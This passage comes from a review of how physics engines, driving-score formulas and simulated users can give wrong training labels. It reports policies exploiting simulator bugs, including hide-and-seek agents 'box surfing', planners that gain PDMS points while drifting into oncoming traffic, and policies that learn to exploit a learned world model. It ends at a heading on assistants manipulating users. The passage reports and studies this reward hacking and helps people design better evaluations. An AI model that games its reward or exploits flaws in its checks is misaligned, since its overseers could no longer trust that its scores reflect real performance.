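Zhou and colleagues audited benchmarks and did not train a policy on the verdicts. But anyone who used the same success checks to label preference pairs would have had wrong verdicts on the same attempts. The table allows a rough estimate of how many labels would be wrong. Suppose each pair consists of one recorded success and one recorded failure, picked at random, and the replays show the true outcomes. Then only about half of the labels would be right. Both attempts really succeeded in about 46% of pairs and really failed in about 2%, so those pairs should have been ties. In another 2%, the real failure would be labeled as the better attempt.

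Most of the wrong labels would therefore record a preference where there should be none. These labels would only add noise if the ejections were entirely due to chance. Chance does play a part. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the artifact in 21 failed attempts at the can task, and it succeeded in 10 of them with the physics unchanged.

The physics engine can throw a can out of the basket only if the robot has put it there. An attempt that drops the can on the table fails with or without this bug. The bug therefore mainly penalises good behaviour, and a policy trained on the labels might learn to avoid placing cans close to a thin wall, even though such placements work on a real robot.

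The bug also affected comparisons between policies. Zhou and colleagues tested five models in both versions of the engine and on a real two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first in RoboTwin as released but fourth on the robot. Repairing the engine raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.40 to 0.97.

These results are encouraging but fragile, because each model made only 30 attempts on the robot, and second and fourth place were three successes apart. HyVLA also succeeded in 196 of 200 further attempts in the repaired engine, a rate that would have tied it for first place. The researchers retrained every model on real demonstrations before the robot test, so the results show whether the simulator ranks models correctly, not how well one trained policy transfers.

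Other engines handle overlaps differently. Zhou and colleagues placed RoboTwin's can in 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of them with a real overlap, and released it. PhysX threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. But overlaps also occur in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, where 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes have objects partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out before the policy begins to act, and policies do about as well in those scenes as in the others. This error is nearly harmless for labels, because both candidates start from the same scene.

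In RoboLab, which runs on PhysX, some objects stick to a gripper that has already opened. A simple rule flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts for this. The researchers checked 20 of those by eye, and in half of them the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. Only 5 of the 179 attempts succeeded, so the error rarely helped these policies. It could do more harm in training, because a policy that can carry a drill on one open finger doesn't need to learn to grasp it.

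### Policies that use the errors

OpenAI observed similar behavior in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in MuJoCo with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in.

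The players also learned to exploit what Baker and colleagues call "inaccuracies of the physics simulations". Captions from OpenAI's account of the project, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, give two examples. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, which left the seekers with no way in. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

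In the project's best-known trick, seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues explain that the game lets players push themselves along whether or not they are touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. In this case the engine computed the result of the rule correctly, but the designers hadn't thought about what the rule allowed.

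Surfing appeared only after 380 million games, so a check early in training would have missed it, and the researchers had believed that the players had no new strategies left to find. The players learned from the game's score, not from preference pairs, but labels based on that score would have favoured the same tricks. An attempt that kept the hiders out of sight by pushing a ramp out of the play area would be labelled better than one that played fairly but failed to hide them.

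Simulated creatures can also exploit errors that depend on the simulator's time step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve such creatures by repeatedly copying and varying the best performers. Karl Sims, a computer artist and co-author, evolved swimming creatures that exploited the errors of Euler's method. In another experiment, creatures shrank to a few cells because the simulator took longer time steps for small bodies, which made its errors larger. The researchers fixed such faults as they found them. Wong and colleagues describe simulated navigation robots that learned to slide along walls.

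### A learned simulator that had never seen a fall

A learned simulator avoids contact-solver errors, but its predictions depend on what its training recordings contain. Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that predicts how the ANYmal D robot will move. The network takes the robot's recent states and joint commands, predicts the next state, and uses that prediction as input for the following one. A policy can therefore learn to walk using only the network's predictions.

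The developers had released a recording of 10,000 rows, which covers 200 seconds of walking on flat ground and contains no falls. Singh rebuilt the network, trained several versions on this recording, and then used three of them as simulators to train policies. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes inside these simulators, but in all 80 episodes run in physics.

"Physics" here means Singh's MuJoCo model of the ANYmal, not a real robot. The 10,000 rows are also simulated. The result therefore shows a gap between a learned simulator and a physics engine, and a real robot might have done better or worse. The MuJoCo model is at least good enough for walking, since the original developers' released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there.

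The network learns from the recording when to end an episode, so if no recorded episode ends in a fall, it can always predict "still standing" without making a mistake on that data. Suppose a policy earns one point per step for following its speed command and tips over after 20 steps. In MuJoCo, the episode ends there and the policy gets 20 points. In the learned simulator, it can continue in positions that no real robot could hold and get 100 points after 100 steps. Training would then not favor a careful gait that scores 90, and a preference label based on the two totals would rank the falling gait higher.

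Singh's measurements fit this explanation. Even when given the true history of a robot that was about to fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy. The ratio was 1.9 for a policy trained in the developers' own released simulator, which had learned from much more data.

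Choosing among these policies by imagined score would have selected one that couldn't walk. The three policies that always fell earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their simulators, while the policy from the released simulator earned 2.07 and fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the released simulator subtracts a penalty when its five internal predictions disagree and the rebuilt ones did not.

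The lack of falls in the recordings probably isn't the whole explanation. The released simulator also missed all eight of its own policy's falls that Singh tested, yet that policy mostly walked. Singh then trained new simulators on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including random and heavily disturbed movements, and the resulting policies still couldn't walk. One learned to end its imagined episodes immediately because the penalty for disagreement exceeded any reward it could get by walking. Singh attributes part of this to his own mistakes, including too little training, so the experiment doesn't show whether recordings with enough falls would have been sufficient.

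More accurate predictions did not reliably help either. Singh retrained the released simulator briefly on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of the retrained copies. All 18 predicted one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The recordings used to measure accuracy contain competent walking, while a policy in training also tries bad movements. Running the developers' policy inside each copy better predicted which ones would produce a walking policy. But that test requires a policy that already works, and it may only have measured how much each copy had changed from the original.

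*WoVR* (2026) describes the same danger for robot arms trained inside learned simulators. It warns that a simulator can generate video that looks plausible but is physically wrong, and that the policy will learn to exploit the false successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains another network to estimate how reliable each simulated rollout is and gives doubtful ones less weight. The network looks for warning signs that the researchers chose by hand, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other errors.

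### Whether a better simulator would be safe

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the simulator but lower in reality. This is a reversed preference label applied to whole policies. The paper shows that improving the simulator is unlikely to remove every such pair.

The main result concerns policies that can vary continuously, as neural networks can. For these policies, a simulator avoids reversed pairs only if it ranks all of them exactly as reality does, or if it gives them all the same score and is therefore useless for training. Otherwise, some slight change to a policy's action probabilities will raise its simulated score and lower its real score, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

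Choosing from a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. A scoring rule nearly always has an imperfect substitute that never reverses the order of the listed policies. The paper shows with a counterexample that the same guarantee does not hold for physics. A small change in how objects move affects everything that happens afterwards, so its effect on the scores is harder to limit.

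The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist, but not that the reversals are large or that training will find them. Losing a tenth of a percentage point to an exploit would matter little for a robot. The paper therefore considers a weaker standard that tolerates small discrepancies, and uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma to calculate how far ahead a policy can safely plan. This safe horizon gets longer as the simulator becomes more accurate at each step. However, a short horizon would not have protected against the error with the thrown can, because the whole error happened in a single step.

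## When the scoring rule leaves out what matters

A label can also be wrong because the scoring formula omits something that matters, such as the dent in the dropped can. Automated driving is a good place to look for such gaps because researchers publish the formulas and many groups train on them. One of the most widely used formulas comes from *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on recordings of real driving.

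### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM gives a driving policy the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, along with the car's speed and a command to go left, right or straight on. The policy answers with a path for the next four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows this path while all other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after an earlier rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

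PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by the distance that the rule-based planner could cover safely. It can't exceed 1.
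- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading at any point on the path, and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car follows a van round a corner. It covers 18 metres where the rule-based planner would cover 24, so EP is 0.75. It stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps its distance and moves smoothly. Its score is 1 × 1 × (3.75 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.896, which researchers usually report as 89.6. If the car came too close to the van, TTC would be 0 and the score would drop to 47.9. If it cut the corner across the pavement, the score would be 0. If it covered all 24 metres but braked too hard, it would score 83.3, so a label based on PDMS would favour the slower, smoother path.

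The multiplication avoids a problem with the driving reward in *Uni-RLHF*, where about 13 seconds of waiting lowered the reward as much as a collision. Under PDMS, no amount of progress makes up for hitting a pedestrian. With the weights inside the brackets, a rough ride still lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress. Dauner and colleagues chose these weights to match earlier work, and the top three entries in their 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights.

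The other traffic repeats a recording, so no vehicle brakes for the car or lets it in. If the car pulls out in front of another vehicle and is hit from behind, the collision doesn't count as the car's fault, though on a real road the driver behind would have had to brake hard. PDMS also has no term for traffic lights or stop signs. Dauner and colleagues warn that a high PDMS does not always mean a high score in a closed-loop test, where the car keeps driving and has to deal with the results of its own actions.

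The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8, and nearly all of the points they lose are for progress. A policy can therefore beat them by driving further in the same four seconds. The benchmark also leaves out scenes where the human path scored below 80. This removes recordings with faulty annotations, but presumably also some scenes where a good driver got a low score.

### Preference pairs from the formula

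*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns PDMS into preference labels. Its policy chooses among 8,192 fixed paths made by clustering recorded human driving. In the first stage of training, the policy learns to favour paths that have a high PDMS and are close to the human driver's path in the same scene.

The second stage uses DPO. At each step, the researchers draw 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred path is the one with the best combination of PDMS and similarity to the human path. The rejected path is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 30, so it looks like reasonable driving but scores as dangerous.

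A path that stays on the road, hits nothing and keeps its distance scores at least 5/12, or 42 out of 100, however slow or rough it is. Because of the threshold, such a path is never the rejected one. Every rejected path therefore involves a collision, a near-collision or a departure from the road, so modest changes to the weights would rarely reverse a label. But a policy can't learn from these pairs to avoid other faults, such as driving on the wrong side of an empty road.

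DPO raised the policy's PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0. The collision score improved by 0.6 points, the road score by 0.8, time-to-collision by 1.2 and progress by 0.3. When Shang and colleagues instead paired the paths with the best and worst combined scores, PDMS reached only 89.3. More than half of the gain therefore came from choosing rejected paths that were dangerous but similar to human driving.

In a separate experiment on the first stage, Shang and colleagues removed one source of supervision at a time:

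| Supervision | Progress | Collision | Time to collision | Road | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 77.5 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 85.9 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| Both | 84.0 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 97.3 | 88.8 |

The policy that learned only from PDMS made more progress but drove less safely, and Shang and colleagues describe its behaviour as aggressive. It also got a lower PDMS than the policy with both kinds of supervision, so it was not exploiting the formula. A plausible explanation is that the highest-scoring path in a scene often goes as far as it can without triggering a penalty. A policy that aims for that limit, and has to estimate distances from sensor data, will sometimes overshoot. Human drivers leave a margin, and imitating them may teach the policy to do the same.

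Shang and colleagues also report results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Their policy got a driving score of 62.0, higher than the four methods they compared it with. However, they trained that policy separately on Bench2Drive's own data. The result shows that the training method can work in another simulator, but it doesn't show whether the NAVSIM policy would transfer there. They also give no Bench2Drive result without DPO, so we don't know how much the preference pairs contributed.

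### The same planners before and after training

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of published driving policies, one trained to imitate human drivers and one trained further with reinforcement learning on PDMS or a similar reward. None of these policies learned from preference pairs, but pairs labelled with the same formula would leave out the same things.

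The table shows results before and after the further training. Wobble is the total change in the planned path's turning from one half-second to the next, in radians. Unevenness is the furthest any point moves, in metres, when averaged with its neighbours. PDMS has no term for the last four columns.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Wobble | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
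| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.11 → 0.29 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.11 → 0.28 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.10 → 0.39 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.16 → 0.13 |

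The first four planners gained between 2.6 and 4.2 points of PDMS, but nearly all their other scores in the table got worse. The change in Qwen-Drive's driving-direction score is too small to distinguish from chance. The small ReCogDrive's 1.3-point drop is also modest, equivalent to failing completely in about one more scene out of every 77. But driving into oncoming traffic is a serious mistake even if it is rare.

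To check that PDMS misses such mistakes, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths. The two paths in each pair had the same speeds and almost identical other scores, but one went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean PDMS of the two groups differed by 0.002 points. If direction had been a multiplier, like the road and collision terms, the average difference would have been about 80 points. A preference label based on PDMS would therefore be either a tie or the result of a meaningless difference for such a pair.

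NoRD improved in every column. It started with a much lower score, so it could still gain a lot from things PDMS does measure, such as staying on the road. It also chooses from a fixed set of human-derived paths, which may have kept it from producing wobbly ones, although Zhu and colleagues have not tested this explanation. DriveDPO's policy has a similar restriction and may benefit from it too, but the study did not include it.

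PDMS includes comfort, but the limits are so loose that only 410 of 291,504 planned drives (0.14%) failed the check. The term has almost no effect because it adds the same amount to nearly every path that stays on the road and hits nothing. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple paths among DiffusionDrive's 800 candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 tied paths per scene. Some of these wobbled far more than others, but labels from the formula would not train the policy to prefer the smoother ones.

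Driving behaviour can worsen within a loose limit without causing a real problem. In the nuPlan simulator, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of another planner, Plan-R1, from 85.5 to 88.9. Its average peak jerk along the road also rose by 18%, to 0.90 metres per second cubed. That is far below the limit of 4.13 in NAVSIM's comfort check, and a passenger might not notice the change.

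### Whether a wobbly plan matters

The passenger may not feel the wobble in the plans either. In NAVSIM, a controller steers the simulated car along the plan and smooths out many of the sudden changes. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the wobble in DiffusionDrive's plans by smoothing them, and PDMS changed by less than a point.

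To see what happens when something else carries out the plans, the researchers ran the policies in 288 difficult scenes. Each policy made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version, the usual controller followed the plans. In the other, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it. These are the PDMS results before and after reinforcement learning:

| Planner | With the controller | With exact playback |
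|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

With exact playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes after reinforcement learning, compared with 26 before. Most of its plans included slowing down, but the next plan often replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene it accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and drove off the road.

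Exact playback is unrealistic, because a real car can't follow every plan perfectly. All four planners improved when tested with the controller, which is closer to how a car works. The small ReCogDrive's score for driving direction rose from 93 to 99, although it had fallen in the single-plan test. The training probably did make these policies better at driving with this controller, but a developer who fits a different one would have to test them again. Zhu and colleagues did not test any of the planners on a real road.

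### A longer formula and a human judge

The obvious remedy is to add the missing terms. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use an extended score, EPDMS, for the second version of NAVSIM:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC, for driving direction, is 0.5 if the car travels at least 2 metres against the traffic within a second, and 0 if it travels 6 metres or more. TLC is 0 if the car violates a traffic signal. LK, for lane keeping, is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds. This check is switched off at intersections because the marked centre lines there may be unreliable (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). HC applies the comfort check to the plan together with the car's recent motion, and EC checks that the car's planned motion is consistent from one plan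 to the next.

Cao and colleagues changed the test as well. Other vehicles now react to the car by following simple rules, though pedestrians still don't react. The policy also has to plan from computer-generated views of places near where the human driver was four seconds later. A penalty does not count if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene.

The new terms made some of the earlier gains much smaller. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with the extended formula, the small ReCogDrive's gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.9, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 2.9 to 0.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the complete new test, neither ReCogDrive model nor Qwen-Drive kept a measurable gain, while NoRD kept a gain of 7.9 points. The three planners without a gain also scored much lower on agreement between successive plans. The generated images may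 also have contributed, since the new test used them even for the original scenes.

Every added term needs its own limit and weight, and these can be wrong too. In the extended formula, leaving the centre of the lane lowers the score by the same amount as losing 40% of the possible progress. Suppose one driver moves over slightly to pass a stopped van, and another stays in the lane behind it and covers 30% less of the possible distance. If everything else is equal, the formula ranks the second driver higher.

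In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected cases like this and compared the extended score with human judgment. In 1,166 test pairs, the score agreed with the human choice 41.4% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. But the researchers chose pairs they expected the score to have trouble with, so this is not its agreement rate for driving in general.

In 503 of the pairs, the two paths differed only in progress, and the human driver's path was always the slower one. The formula must therefore score the faster path higher in all of these pairs, but the human judge preferred the slower one in 60% of them. In the other 663 pairs, one path was better on lane keeping and the other on progress, and the judge chose the human driver's path in 92% of them. Song and colleagues appear to have used the formula without the exception for rules that the human driver also broke.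 That exception would remove the penalty when a driver moves over to pass a van, so the official score might match the judge's choices better on some of these pairs.

One of the researchers labelled all the test pairs, discarding those too ambiguous to judge, and nobody measured whether other people would agree. Still, the pairs resemble the choices that remain once a policy has stopped crashing, when most of its candidate paths are safe and differ in how far they go or where they sit in the lane. DriveDPO avoids labelling such choices because its rejected paths are always dangerous. A method that ranked all safe paths by score would produce many labels of the kind that Song and colleagues' judge disputed.

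### What a correlation between benchmarks can settle

Still, policies with a high PDMS tend to do well when they drive continuously. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score. An older metric, the plan's distance from the human path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving in a similar comparison of seven methods.

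The two benchmarks ranked 3 of the 28 pairs of methods in opposite orders. Two of these reversals involved SafeDrive, which had the best collision, road and time-to-collision scores of all eight methods. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalises cars that are too slow or run out of time. Progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for collisions. However, the methods' collision scores were all between 97.8 and 99.5, and with so little variation, the lower correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less.

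DriveDPO was not among the eight because Wang and colleagues did not have a matching NAVSIM score for it. With the two scores that Shang and colleagues report, 90.0 and 62.0, it would rank fourth of nine on NAVSIM and sixth on Bench2Drive, and the correlation would fall to 0.85. One extra method proves little, particularly since its two scores come from separately trained policies, but the drop shows how much the correlation depends on a small sample.

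The correlation may also depend on the closed-loop test. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on turns in three simulators built from real recordings. Four models successfully planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns but completed only 9% to 68% of the turns when they had to drive them. On Odyssey, a simulator that none of the models' developers had used, AutoVLA completed 13% of the turns and garage completed 41%, although AutoVLA had a slightly higher PDMS. Most failures involved no other vehicle; the cars drifted off course inside the junction. NAVSIM does not test whether a policy can recover from its own errors.

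Even a perfect correlation across methods would show only that PDMS can separate weak methods from strong ones, which is useful for choosing between designs. The eight methods differ in their sensors, networks and training, and their driving scores range from 46 to 89, so even a rough measure can put most of them in the right order. Someone who trains on the score needs to know whether the same policy drives better after gaining a point or two. The correlation wouldn't show this, because optimisation can change the behaviours that the score doesn't measure.

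At least two of the eight methods, Hydra-MDP and WoTE, had already used the formula's scores in training and still fit the overall pattern, which partly answers this objection. But this doesn't show what the training changed, because the comparison doesn't include a version of either method trained without those scores. The before-and-after tests by Zhu and colleagues are more relevant, and in those tests the effect of training depended on how the plans were carried out and scored.

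## When the simulated person is unlike real people

The other cars in NAVSIM's first version replay recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. Recordings are less useful for training a chat assistant over several turns, because what people write next depends on the reply they just read. Training therefore needs a simulated user. If real people write, react or judge differently than the simulated user does, the assistant may learn habits that only work in simulation.

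### Training an assistant on simulated conversations

In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, a language model produces the simulated user's goal by summarising what the user wanted in a real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The simulated user and the two judge models receive this goal, but the assistant does not. The conversation lasts until the simulated user ends it or each side has written five messages. Each judge then gives the assistant's replies a score from 0 to 10.

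The simulated user's goal is hidden from the assistant because real users rarely put everything they want into their first message. The assistant has to work out the rest, and should score higher if it does this well. Like the physics engine in robot training, the simulated user determines what happens after each action. If it always answers clearly and politely, the assistant gets no practice with confused or impatient people.

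The rewards were these judge scores, not pairwise labels. Comparing two scores for the same request would give a preference label that depends on the same simulated user.

### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues kept the judges, the scoring instructions and the starting assistant the same and varied only the simulated user. In the simplest version, a language model role-played a person with a given goal and was told to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. In another version, the opening message came from a real conversation and the model role-played the rest. Another added a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one.

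For the final version, the researchers fine-tuned the same underlying model to predict what real users had written in about 270,000 WildChat conversations, instead of relying on role-play instructions. This version also started from real opening messages.

The table shows the average judge score, converted to a scale of 100. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulated user it trained with, and each row is a simulated user in the test. The last row is a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later chats with different versions of ChatGPT. None of the assistants trained with this simulator.

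| Tested with | Untrained | Role-play | Role-play, real opening | Role-play, personality | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

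Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because a cooperative user raises any assistant's score. Simple role-play training raised the score by 20 points in the first row, but the same assistant gained only 12 with either fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained between 20 and 24 points with every user.

The 283 participants in the human study wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply, for at least five turns in total. The assistant trained with a simple role-played user had a win rate of 50.6% against the untrained assistant, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played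 user.

Switching simulated users therefore predicted which assistant people would prefer, but not that the role-play assistant's gain would disappear. A likely reason is that every row used the same judges as training. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep this advantage with any partner.

Results from other judges fit this explanation. Three judge models that played no part in training scored replies on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 requests from real conversations, each with a checklist for a good reply. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Simple role-play training raised this only to 53.6%, while training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 61.5%.

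The human study is too limited to show that role-playing doesn't work, because it included only the simplest version, which also lacked real opening messages. On WildBench, adding those messages raised the result from 53.6% to 56.6%, which is 3 of the 8 points between simple role-play and the fine-tuned user. Adding personalities raised it to 57.7%.

A better role-playing model did not help much. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the personality version with a newer one of the same size, and then with one more than twice as large, but the resulting assistants did about as well as before. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. Size did help fine-tuned simulators, although only the largest produced a clearly better assistant than the others. Assistants trained with simulators of 7 and 14 billion parameters each beat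 the untrained assistant on 68% of WildBench requests, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat it on 75%.

These results come only from English conversations with small assistants of up to three billion parameters. The human study covered only writing, where the choice of simulator may matter most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest for creative writing, fictional role-play and editing, and there was no clear difference for maths or coding. Suh and colleagues also warn that as the assistant changes, it will lead conversations into situations absent from the fine-tuned simulator's data, where the simulator's messages may become unrealistic.

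A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller assistant, which initially satisfied 28.8% of WildBench items. Training with a role-playing user raised this to 39.8%, and training with a fine-tuned one raised it to 40.6%. Both simulators started from real opening messages, so the closest comparison in the earlier study is 56.6% versus 61.5%. The advantage fell from about 5 points to less than 1, perhaps because the simulators were also much smaller. This experiment had no human participants, so the evidence for fine-tuned simulators still comes mainly from the 283 people in the first study.

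Naous and colleagues also trained simulators to rate each reply from the user's point of view before writing the next message. Training on these ratings instead of a separate judge's gave the best result, 41.4%, with less than half the compute. Across 909 conversations, the ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 with those of real users, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing simulators.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

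*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou and colleagues, compares simulators with people directly. It uses τ-bench, a customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. The customer receives an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The assistant looks up and changes records, and a program checks whether the final database is exactly as expected. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant.

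The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the assistant look better than people did. They tended to give all the details at once, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and polite messages 49% of the time, compared with 15% for people. People also complained more openly when something went wrong.

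*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 4,000 conversations about travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. People mostly worked through a task step by step. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

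USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

- **D1 to D4** compare behaviour: communication style (D1), how much information the user gives at a time (D2), how the user expresses and clears up uncertainty (D3), and reactions to errors (D4).
- **ECE**, the expected calibration error, compares the assistant's success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the success rates with simulated and human customers at each level, and average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks.
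- **Eval** measures how closely the simulator's ratings of conversations match people's, with 100 for identical ratings.

Each behaviour score is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100. On this scale, GPT-4o gets 7 out of 100 for short messages and 48 for politeness.

When the researchers compared groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. It was good at reacting to errors (87.6) but poor at communication style (45.1).

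The index hides some differences that matter in training. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were closer to people's than those of any other model in the main comparison, but its overall index was only 61.8 because it behaved so differently from people as a customer. The behaviour scores rely on word lists and text patterns, and they compare averages over all conversations, so a simulator could match people's averages and still respond strangely in a particular conversation. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately.

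Fine-tuning on real messages didn't help here. UserLM-8B, which learned from WildChat users much as Suh and colleagues' best simulator did, scored 62.0, lower than 11 of the 12 general-purpose models in the main comparison. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues expected such difficulties because τ-bench involves long, detailed instructions that open-ended chats lack. Human messages seem to help most when they come from the kind of conversation the assistant is being trained for.

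Instructions based on the study's findings also failed. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial on 50 tasks. Other researchers train simulators to be more realistic. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a judge model can't distinguish its message from the real user's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) combines a similar reward with one for covering the whole task. These rewards should make the messages more realistic, but an assistant could still learn to exploit differences the judge misses.

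### Whose verdict counts as success

The simulated customers also rated the assistant too highly. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, the model overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall scores were too high by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

The program's database check hardly matched people's judgments. Of the conversations that failed the check, customers considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. They also gave both groups of conversations nearly the same ratings for efficiency and other qualities.

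These figures suggest how often customers would agree with such a check's preference labels. If each pair contains one random conversation that passed and one that failed, and both percentages use the same threshold for success, the customers would agree with the label in about 20% of pairs and prefer the other conversation in 23%. They would see no difference in success in the remaining 57%.

The customers could still have been wrong, because a person who reads that a refund has gone through can't see whether it has, while the program can check. Later audits also found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and checks. Labels from the database and labels from the customer measure different things, and an assistant trained on only one kind can neglect what the other measures.

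### Assistants that learn to manipulate the user

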